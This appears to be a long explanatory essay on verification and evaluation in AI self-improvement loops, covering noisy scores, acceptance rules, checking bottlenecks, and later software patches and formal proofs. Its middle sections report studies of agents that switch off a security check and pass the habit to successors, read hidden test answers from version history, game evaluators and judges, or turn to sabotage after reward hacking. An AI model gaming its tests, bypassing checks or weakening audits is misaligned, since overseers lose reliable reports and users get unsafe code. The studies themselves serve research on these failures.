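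One extra instruction probably leaves most outcomes unchanged, so pairing should help a lot when testing the bug-fixing agent. The model's own randomness limits this benefit, since even two runs of the same agent will differ on some tasks. Repeating each task reduces the effect of this randomness. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks halves the variance, so when new tasks are available, they reduce it more than the same number of repeats.

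### Why the best score exaggerates

These calculations are for a single comparison, but a loop tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score. That change may be good or just lucky, and the more changes the loop tries, the more luck tends to inflate the highest score.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate the size of this effect for a loop in which nothing works. It scores the original agent and 99 proposals, all equally good, and accepts any proposal that beats the best score so far. The $i$th score has a one in $i$ chance of being the highest yet, so the expected number of accepted changes is:

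$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100} \approx 4.2$$

On average, the final score is 2.5 standard deviations above the first. With 500 tasks and a success rate of 50 per cent, one standard deviation is 2.2 points, so the agent seems to climb from 50 to about 55.6 per cent in about four steps. Its expected gain on new tasks is zero. Real loops usually exaggerate the gain less, because the calculation treats the errors in the scores as independent, while candidates that attempt the same tasks have partly correlated errors.

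*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds two other ways a loop can accept a false improvement. The more rounds of testing the loop runs, the more likely it is that a candidate that is no better will pass by chance. And if the loop keeps using the same tasks, it uses earlier results on them to design later candidates, which gradually fit those particular tasks. Standard statistical corrections account for the number of tests but assume that the candidates weren't designed around the test data.

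Their method, REUSE, keeps a separate test set and tells the improver only whether it accepted a change, never the scores. The improver can still use other development data freely. Since only the decisions leak out, Sun and colleagues can count every possible history of decisions and divide the permitted error among them. Each candidate in round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes, gets:

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

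Here $\alpha$ is the chance of accepting even one false improvement in the whole run, and $K$ is the number of candidates per round. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent and eight candidates, each candidate is tested at the 0.16 per cent level in the first round. Suppose a candidate and the current system differ on 100 tasks and the candidate wins 60 of them. If the two were equally good, the candidate would win at least 60 by chance 2.8 per cent of the time, so it would pass an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level but fail at 0.16 per cent.

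By round 100, after three accepted changes, the allowance is about $4 \times 10^{-16}$. That looks impossibly strict, but the smallest gain that the method can reliably detect grows much more slowly:

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

With 2,000 test tasks and disagreement on 10 per cent of them, it rises from 2.7 points in the first round to 6.0 in round 100.

Sun and colleagues tried this on a loop in which a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds, and 50,000 separate examples supplied an estimate of the real gains. These are the results for 30 runs with a test set of 2,000 examples:

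| Rule for accepting a change | Real gain, in points | Accepted changes per run | False improvements, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if above the current one | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Ordinary 5 per cent test of each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5 per cent split equally over all possible tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

Another common rule did worse than any of these on false improvements, which made up 20.7 per cent of the changes it accepted. REUSE, the stricter rule, accepted no false improvements. Taking the highest score still led to an equally good program, because the real gains outweighed its 75 mistakes. Its score on the reused test set overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points. But REUSE reached the same result with about three changes instead of thirteen, which leaves fewer changes for people to review and for the successor to inherit.

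Avoiding false improvements means missing some real ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every false one if a candidate's behaviour can depend on whether the procedure accepts it and nothing limits the tests needed. With a finite list of candidates and a bounded test, a program can check them all, but this guarantees an improvement only on that test.

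### How checking limits the speed of a cycle

AI has made candidates much faster to produce, and checking has not always kept up. Let a cycle take one unit of time, of which generation takes a share $g$ and everything else takes $1-g$. If generation becomes $s$ times faster, the cycle takes $(1-g)+g/s$, so its speed increases by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-g)+g/s}$$

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole program, and it also applies to producing and checking changes to an AI system. Suppose the developers of a bug-fixing agent need six hours to produce a change and four to check it. If generation becomes ten times faster, the cycle drops from 10 hours to 4.6, a speed-up of 2.2. Checking then takes 87 per cent of the cycle, up from 40 per cent, so further work on generation gains very little. Even instant generation would raise the speed-up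 only to 2.5.

The problem gets worse as improvements get smaller. If the next improvement is half as large, detecting it takes four times as many tasks. Running those tasks one after another would increase checking time from four hours to 16 and the whole cycle to 16.6 hours, longer than it took before generation sped up. Developers with enough machines can avoid the delay by running the tasks in parallel, but they still pay for four times as many.

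They can also produce new candidates while the old ones are still in testing. That keeps the machines busy, but the new candidates can't benefit from the pending results.

### What a counterexample adds

More informative feedback can reduce the number of checks needed. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) measures this with small programs built from logic gates. In the larger version, each program has eight true-or-false inputs and seven gates, and each gate is AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). That makes $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible programs. The repair agent starts with AND at every gate and has to reproduce a table of correct outputs that it can't see. The verifier tests all 256 input combinations, then either accepts the program or returns one combination for which the program's output is wrong, along with the correct output.

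One search submits candidates in a fixed order without using these counterexamples. It needs 1,094 calls to the verifier on average, because the right program is on average halfway down the list. The other search uses the same order but skips any candidate that gets any counterexample found so far wrong. It needs 10.42 calls on average and never more than 35. Both searches find the same program.

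The counterexamples didn't make more tasks solvable. Either search can eventually solve all 2,187 tasks if it can edit all seven gates. When Lu allowed edits only to the four gates nearest the inputs, either search could solve just 81, and better feedback could not have raised that number.

Lu used no language model. The total saving is smaller than the two averages suggest, because the second search still has to examine each candidate it skips, and Lu doesn't count that work. The saving matters when the verifier takes up most of the time or money. If every call were a one-hour laboratory experiment, the first search would take six and a half weeks and the second about ten hours.

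Detailed feedback helps in Lu's setup, while REUSE works by withholding details, because the two evaluators check different sets of inputs. Lu's verifier tries every possible input, so a program that fits all its answers is correct. REUSE has only a sample of cases, and a search that learns the details of that sample can fit its quirks. A loop with a limited supply of tests can get some of the benefit of each approach by giving the improver detailed feedback on development tasks and only a yes or no on the tasks that decide acceptance.

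### Does verification or capability set the frontier?

Checking might also determine where self-improvement can happen. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, the paper that introduced MetaRSI, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) claim that "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier." They counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 domains and placed each domain on a five-step ladder by how its results can be checked. The steps are executable tests or exact answers, simulation, reproduction of a published result, experiments with an instrument, and expert judgement with no agreed answer. All but two of the loops were in domains on the first three steps.

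Models do about as well on exam questions in economics, history and philosophy as in many fields where loops exist, but Tan and colleagues found no loop in any of the three. Robotic manipulation had one, although the models' capability score there was only 12.8 out of 100. The correlations with the number of loops point the same way:

| Factor | Correlation with number of loops | After controlling for the other factor |
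|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of checking | −0.75 | −0.67 |
| Capability of models | +0.64 | +0.45, not significant |

This is good evidence that researchers build loops where checking takes few resources, but weaker evidence that capability doesn't matter. Only 17 domains had a capability score, so a real correlation of 0.45 would fail to reach significance more than half the time. The scores come from tests of knowledge, which Tan and colleagues treat as an upper bound on practical ability, and a poor measure of capability would make its effect look smaller than it is. Finally, the count includes loops regardless of how much they improved a system.

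Capability matters even when the evaluator stays the same. STOP improved with GPT-4 but got worse with weaker models, and even a perfect checker can't help with problems that a model never solves. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that small models often turned correct answers into wrong ones when revising, while models with 12 billion weights or more came closer to the results they could reach with the correct answers supplied. A 4-billion-weight model improved by itself on logic puzzles with two or three characters but couldn't progress to puzzles with six to eight. When a model evaluates its own work, capability and verification aren't separate causes of improvement.

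Wei's version of the claim allows for this because it also makes capability a condition, predicting that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". The claim by Tan and colleagues describes well where people have built loops so far, but it is too strong as a law about what limits improvement.

A loop does not always need a reliable verifier, either. The forest-cover program improved just as much with a rule that misjudged one change in five. Such a rule can work when mistakes do little damage and real gains are large compared with the noise. The survey by Chen and colleagues notes that no one has established how little outside feedback a loop needs.

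A weak check can also save money by screening out candidates before a stronger one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are real improvements, a quick test costs $1 and a full test costs $100. If the quick test passes 90 per cent of the good candidates and 5 per cent of the others, 18 good ones and 49 others go on to the full test. The total cost is $7,700 instead of $100,000, but two improvements are lost. The quick test is good enough only for rejecting candidates, since nearly three quarters of those it passes are no better than the original.

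Tan and colleagues suggest the same order for laboratories, with a simulation first, then a small bench experiment, and the full instrument last. Only the few candidates that pass the earlier tests reach the last step, which is the most expensive and least reversible. This order works badly if the quick test consistently rejects one valuable kind of change. For instance, a ten-minute trial of the bug-fixing agent can't show that its patches will make a project easier to maintain a year later, so changes with only that benefit would never reach the full test.

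## How wrong feedback is rewarded and flaws pass to successors

A test that misses one kind of fault does more harm in a self-improvement loop than in ordinary use, because the loop builds the next version on whatever the test rewards. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of two coding agents that get past a permission check with the same workaround. One agent does not keep the workaround after the task ends. The other gets a high score, saves the workaround as a reusable skill and applies it to later jobs. A model trained on records of those jobs may then learn it too.

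### How one bad lesson spreads

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, followed a flaw along this path in three self-editing systems. They supplied coding exercises that an agent could pass only by switching off a standard security check. Doing so was reasonable on the exercises' own test machines, but it is dangerous in ordinary code. The flaw then took hold in four steps:

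1. The agent leaves the check on, as it normally would, and fails. The failures go into its records.
2. It edits its standing instructions to switch the check off for this kind of task. Its score rises, so the loop keeps the edit.
3. Later versions start with the edited instructions.
4. They follow the instructions on ordinary tasks as well, where nothing requires the check to be off.

Roesner and Kohno twice ran Hyperagents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, for five generations. After each run, they gave an evolved agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each, and all 30 solutions switched off the check. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the exercises never switched it off. A system called SICA gave the same results.

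The flaw did not appear in the Darwin Gödel Machine under its fixed prompt, which calls for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. It appeared only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote that prompt to encourage reusable code. Even then, one model wrote the faulty tool but never used it, and Sonnet 4.5 left the check on by default. With only one or two runs per setting, these results show that the flaw can spread, but not how often it would.

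The flaw persisted after the bad exercises were removed. Roesner and Kohno let one contaminated agent from each system keep evolving, either on clean exercises or on a general security benchmark, and between 27 and 30 of every 30 solutions still had the flaw. Code without the check works on ordinary tasks, so the clean exercises put no pressure on the loop to delete the instruction. Exercises written to penalise this flaw cut the count to 8 in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine and to zero in the other two systems, though only Hyperagents deleted the faulty instruction altogether.

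### Why more testing doesn't remove a shared bias

More tests make a lucky win less likely, but they don't help when the evaluator consistently prefers the wrong thing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate the two kinds of error by writing a system's score as

$$\text{score} = u + b + \varepsilon$$

where $u$ is its true quality, $b$ is the evaluator's bias towards it and $\varepsilon$ is chance, the only part that more tasks average out. Now suppose that someone audits the final system with another evaluator, which shares a fraction $\lambda$ of the bias. If the audit has no other systematic error, the expected result is:

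$$\text{audited gain} = \text{true gain} + \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

Suppose a judge gives confident-sounding answers eight extra points, and a self-improvement loop raises the share of such answers from 20 to 70 per cent. The average score rises by four points although the answers are no better. An audit by the same judge ($\lambda = 1$) shows the same four-point gain on new questions, whether it uses a hundred or a million. An audit by a judge that shares half the bias shows a two-point gain, and grading against an answer key shows no gain.

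### A judge that accepted more and more wrong answers

Chen, Zhu and Zheng open their October 2026 audit with two cases in which a loop's own scores and an outside check disagreed. One comes from Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). A model with 4 billion weights answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without a key. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted an average of 94 per cent of answers to 1,319 test questions across three runs, up from 72 per cent. Average accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20 per cent.

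The new errors also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. This table shows how many of the wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the runs:

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3, 4 billion weights) | 65% | 91% |
| A larger Qwen3 model (14 billion) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 76% | 92% |
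| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

A judge from another company isn't necessarily independent. When Zhou used the agreement of all three judges as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent.

If the model's accuracy is $a$, the judge can overstate it by at most $1-a$, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without showing its reasoning. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy started at 84 per cent and the final gap was only 9 points. Inflation did not appear on a test of factual questions that the model mostly got right, and it appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model. Rewarding agreement with the answer key instead of the judge's approval removed the inflation and raised accuracy by three points, which is good evidence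 that the judge's reward caused the problem.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found a similar split with separate judges. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 per cent with no detectable gain in the accuracy of the model's first-choice answers. With the weakest judge, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about a third to 2 per cent. Training made randomly sampled answers more accurate, by 13 and 23 points in two cases, but only because they moved closer to the answer each model already preferred.

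### A robot that passed its tests and failed its task

The audit's other case is *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026). In it, coding agents spent several weeks rewriting the software of a simulated kitchen robot that had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. A proposed change had to fix a recorded failure and was then supposed to beat the old version in new scenes and on a separate task. The loop ran for 123 rounds and accepted dozens of changes, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

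A bad evaluator caused part of the trouble. It counted any object inside a sphere around the base of the arm as reachable. The agents learned to park the robot so that the object was on the sphere's surface, and hundreds of recorded "successes" lie within a millimetre of it. The arm couldn't grasp anything from there. Wang doesn't call this reward hacking in the adversarial sense, since the agents met the evaluator's criterion, but the score no longer served its purpose.

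Some changes were real improvements that couldn't affect the result. The task has about fifteen steps, and improving step $j$ by $\Delta p_j$ changes the chance of overall success by

$$\Delta S = \pi_j \,\Delta p_j \prod_{i>j} p_i$$

where $\pi_j$ is the chance of getting as far as step $j$ and the product is the chance of completing everything after it. Suppose the robot reaches the grasp in 5 per cent of attempts and finishes the later steps 10 per cent of the time. Raising the grasp's success rate from 40 to 80 per cent then adds only 0.2 percentage points to overall success. Just five attempts in every hundred test the grasp at all, so the loop also learns little about it. In Wang's run, more than half the attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step.

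Bad records also passed mistakes on to later agents. When an agent asked for research into a better vision model, the software sometimes filed the request as a code change, tested it, and recorded a failed attempt. Later agents read the record and stopped asking, even though nobody had tried the idea. Wang later found that an existing vision model correctly picked out the top shelf in all four recorded views tested.

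People made 113 repairs to the testing and memory software, about two for each of the agents' accepted changes. This was one long run without a control, and the robot's vision components were also too weak, so the stall can't be blamed on the evaluator alone. Not every robotics loop stalls. Wang cites ENPIRE, a system with automatic resets and checks, whose agents reached near-perfect success on real-world manipulation tasks.

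In 24 of the 114 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, gains on the signal used during development carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate evaluation. One system that reads heart traces cut its error rate on the feedback set from 40 to 21 per cent in three rounds, but its gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4. Most studies don't report the two kinds of score in a way that would reveal such a gap.

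### An agent that found the answers

Reward hacking can be as direct as finding the answers to a test. While preparing their Hyperagents experiments, Roesner and Kohno noticed that the coding agent sometimes recovered the hidden tests and model solutions from the exercise's version history. The system had reset the files to a version without the answers, but the history still contained a later version with them. An agent that finds the answers gets a high score without becoming a better programmer, and selection then favours versions that look for answers.

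Only Sonnet 4.5, the strongest coding model in the experiments, exposed the leak. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had the same weakness, and the Hyperagents team confirmed the problem and the fix. The older models in the team's own coding runs may never have exploited it. A more capable model can therefore exploit a test that was secure enough for an earlier generation.

### Model collapse and the loss of variety

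Training data can pass on errors even when no evaluator rewards them. Suppose a rare construction appears in one text in 1,000, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the construction is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37 per cent. The successor then can't learn it, and neither can any later model that trains only on the successor's output. Model collapse is this kind of loss repeated over many generations. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 and found that rare content disappears first.

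The usual reply is that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. A simple calculation shows why. Each generation estimates an average from $n$ examples that the previous generation produced, and chance adds an error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. If each generation uses only the newest examples, the errors pile up. If it pools them with all the earlier data, including the original real data, each new error counts for less:

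$$\text{newest data only: } \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{all data pooled: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{1}{k^2} \;<\; 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times its initial value without pooling and 1.63 times with it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that pooling also prevented collapse in experiments with small language models.

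Filtering can also help by adding outside information about which examples are good, as the filter on Python programs did in self-play. But a filter can only remove examples, so it can't restore a rare construction that has disappeared, and a filter that always favours the same style will speed up the loss of variety. Gong and colleagues distinguish collapse from safety failure, since a model can become repetitive or inaccurate without breaking any safety constraint.

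### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can also miss a trait that isn't visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number. A student model trained on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. They argue that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's output moves its weights closer to the other's overall.

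Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tie it to LoRA, a form of training that leaves a model's weights fixed and adds a small set of new ones. With the right number of added weights, a student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers, up from 9 per cent before training. When they removed the standard opening prompt that the student had seen in training, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1.

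Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it when training all the weights of a model with only 160 million. The two experiments differ in the size and type of model, so the disagreement is still open. Tang and colleagues also tested how closely related teacher and student have to be. They tried many training settings and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers:

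| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

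A shared origin isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. This matters for self-improvement because a successor often starts from the same weights as the model that writes its training data. In these small models, much of the signal came from how often each number appeared. Made-up lists with the same frequencies but no other pattern kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. In a larger family of models, they kept only 5 to 36 per cent.

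Models can also pass on traits more harmful than a taste for wolves. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 students with teachers that had learned to misbehave. The kind of misbehaviour a student picked up depended on the teacher, and how much it picked up depended on the data. Misbehaviour could spread substantially even when a well-behaved model had written the training responses.

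### Wider misbehaviour and weakened safety

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model cheated, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear when the training prompts described the cheating as acceptable. So the harm seems to depend partly on what the model learns cheating means, and exploiting one test doesn't make a model generally untrustworthy.

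*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common fixes can hide this kind of misbehaviour so that it appears only in particular contexts. A successor whose safety training only partly worked could therefore pass a safety test that resembles that training and still fail elsewhere.

Safety can also weaken without any cheating. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on their own output, even when the output contained nothing explicitly harmful. It suggests following self-improvement with a short round of safety training. An agent's memories can have a similar effect. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gave agents memories shaped by misleading past experience, and attacks succeeded much less often after the researchers removed those memories. But self-modification doesn't always weaken safety. The agents that Roesner and Kohno evolved on clean exercises kept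 using the security check every time.

### What protects the next version

The simplest defence is to protect the tests, so that the agent can't read the answers, edit the scoring program or learn the details of the tests that decide acceptance. This would have stopped the agent that searched the version history, but it doesn't correct a biased judge, which can be just as wrong about a hidden question. Of the 90 studies in the audit that call their systems recursively self-improving, 14 let the system change its own evaluator, and eight of those had no fixed outside reference to check the changes.

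An evaluator's independence depends on how it reaches a verdict. Zhou's judge accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers even when told to recalculate them, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A version that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer was used as a training reward and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but the trained model's accuracy did not change. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly. On coding tasks, it made the weakest judge slightly worse.

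Adding reviewers is less reliable. SICA already had a panel of three model reviewers, and they approved the instruction to switch off the security check. In one run, the agent that proposed the edits had called the instruction a "security anti-pattern", but the panel asked only for simpler wording. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer to check only security. It approved the change in the first generation because the agent would otherwise fail the exercises, and half of the test solutions had the flaw. It objected in the next generation, after which all the solutions were safe. A rule that rejects insecure changes whatever their score would avoid this conflict between security and score, but someone has to know which kinds of change to forbid.

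When prevention fails, developers need a record that shows where each change came from, which tests it passed and which later versions used it. Gong and colleagues point out that the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove that they inherited it, since one model can make the same mistake twice. The record should also cover failures. To correct the robot's faulty memory, Wang labelled each idea with a status, such as rejected after a test, waiting or never tried, and counted only tested rejections against an idea. This recovered lost research requests, but the robot still didn't complete its task.

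With a good record, developers can roll a system back to an earlier version. In the Hyperagents runs, the bad instruction had appeared by the second or third generation, so restoring a version from before then would remove it, along with every useful change made since. If a model has already trained on the contaminated agent's work, the developers also have to find and discard that data and any models built from it. Pu and colleagues add that a system able to revise its own auditing or rollback procedures could undermine them, which is a strong reason to keep the records and saved versions where the system can't edit them.

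## Software engineering: fast tests and slow review

Programmers routinely saved and restored old versions of their code long before AI wrote any of it, and undoing a bad change takes one command. Code is easy to copy, so developers can try a thousand candidates on a thousand machines without disturbing the version that people use. They also find many mistakes quickly, because a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, rejects some errors within seconds, and a project's tests often finish within minutes. This is a large part of why so many self-improvement loops work on code. But these quick checks cover only some of what makes a change good.

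### One patch from start to finish

Suppose a calendar program leaves out events on the last day of the month. The bug-fixing agent takes a few minutes to find a line that selects events "before 31 May" and change it to "up to and including 31 May". But the program treats a date as the first instant of that day, so an event at midnight now appears, but one at three in the afternoon is still missing.

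The compiler accepts the patch because the code is valid. The agent then runs two sets of tests. One set reproduces the reported bug, so it should fail on the old code and pass on the new. The other checks that what worked before still works. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people have screened for faulty tasks, grades patches with the same two kinds of tests. If the test for this bug happens to use an event at midnight, the patch passes.

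Next, a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) reads the patch. The maintainer might notice the missing afternoon, or might object that the project already has a function for date ranges. If neither happens, the patch goes into the main version of the code, and some weeks later the error causes a user to miss an appointment.

| Check | Usual delay | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
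| Compiler | Seconds | A little computing time | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Tests | Minutes to hours | Computing time, and the work of writing the tests | Cases that nobody thought to test |
| Review | Hours to days | Attention from someone who knows the code | Rare failures, and problems that appear only under heavy use |
| Use in production | Days to months | Harm to users when something fails | Flaws that nobody triggers or reports |
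| Maintenance | Years | Extra work on every later change | The cause, once hundreds of other changes have followed |

Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI points out that developers in real projects write tests to check one particular change, so a different but correct solution may fail them. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. Small differences between top-scoring models may therefore reflect flawed tasks more than skill.

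### Would a maintainer merge it?

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) measured how much the tests miss. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The reviewers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

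The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so a maintainer's verdict is a noisy measurement. METR allowed for this by treating 68 per cent as full marks, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. Maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 of the bugs, and found only one bug where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

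The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after review. But maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap was not measured on current agents. METR found some sign that the gap was widening by about ten points a year, but this mostly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at their release.

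A loop that judged each change by maintainers' verdicts would be extremely slow. Detecting a one-point gain can take 7,840 tasks even when both versions attempt the same ones, or 15,680 patches. With enough machines, developers can test that many overnight, but a person spending ten minutes on each patch would need about 2,600 hours to review them, well over a year of full-time work. So the loop selects for passing tests instead. Developers can still review a few hundred patches as an occasional audit, which is enough to detect a gap as large as the one METR found.

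### Do developers finish sooner?

An AI-written patch that needs corrections can still save time if correcting it is quicker than writing one from scratch. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saves time in a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The AI tools they used are now almost two years old.

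A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers from the original study took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

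One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight others that take an hour each with or without AI. All ten take 12 hours with AI and 48 without, a time saving of 75 per cent. If the developer leaves the two large tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Task times were also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimated speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent depending on the context, but it can't correct for work that never entered the data. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its trial provides little evidence of how much more.

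### More findings than people can check

Security flaw reports are a more recent example of AI output growing faster than people's capacity to check it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models to find flaws that an attacker could exploit. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the project had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by early November 2026. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 5,276 that someone had validated as real and distinct, and 217 with a public fix.

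Anthropic had said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". But there was also a backlog in repairs, since maintainers had already received reports of 4,866 validated flaws that had no recorded fix. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to its public list and marked 15 more as fixed. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the list doesn't show yet, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

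The burden depends heavily on how many reports are wrong. In an earlier update, Anthropic reported that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that its model rated as high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real and 62.4 per cent as high or critical. By contrast, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool cURL, analysed 34 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and 6 were minor. Specialists have searched cURL for years, so it may have few real flaws left, which would make false alarms a larger share of what a model reports.

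Other engineers can filter the reports before they reach maintainers. Tech Trenches' *Why AI Security Tools Still Need Your Engineers* describes an OpenAI project that proposed 64 patches to 19 open-source projects in its first week, after engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits had checked every finding by hand. This saves the maintainers time, but the engineers have to do the checking.

### Proof instead of testing

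Formal verification removes much of this checking, because a program does it. The work has three parts:

1. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do.
2. A person or a model writes a proof that the code meets it, in a language such as Lean or Rocq.
3. A proof checker goes through every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

For example, ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. If $C$ compresses data $x$ at setting $\ell$ and $D$ decompresses it, one of the main theorems is:

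$$D(C(x,\ell)) = x \quad\text{for every } \ell \text{ and every } x \text{ shorter than } 2^{30} \text{ bytes}$$

Testing could not establish this. There are $2^{64}$ possible eight-byte inputs, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need 585 years to try them all. A proof covers all of them and every longer input up to the limit of about a gigabyte.

In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that writing machine-checked proofs is an ideal job for language models, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the agent can try again. People have to trust the checker, which is a small program, but they don't have to read the proof. If a coding agent proved its patches correct, maintainers wouldn't have to review them for correctness, but they would still have to discuss whether the project wants them.

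People still have to read the theorem above and judge whether it proves enough. The equation would hold even if $C$ and $D$ both returned their input unchanged, in which case nothing would get smaller. The lean-zip project has other proofs about the compression format itself, but a reader who saw only this equation could easily think it was enough.

### A few weeks and 20 person-years

Proofs like these used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the small core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of code.

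In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that verification has become practical for ordinary projects. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that each of 239 such programs finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

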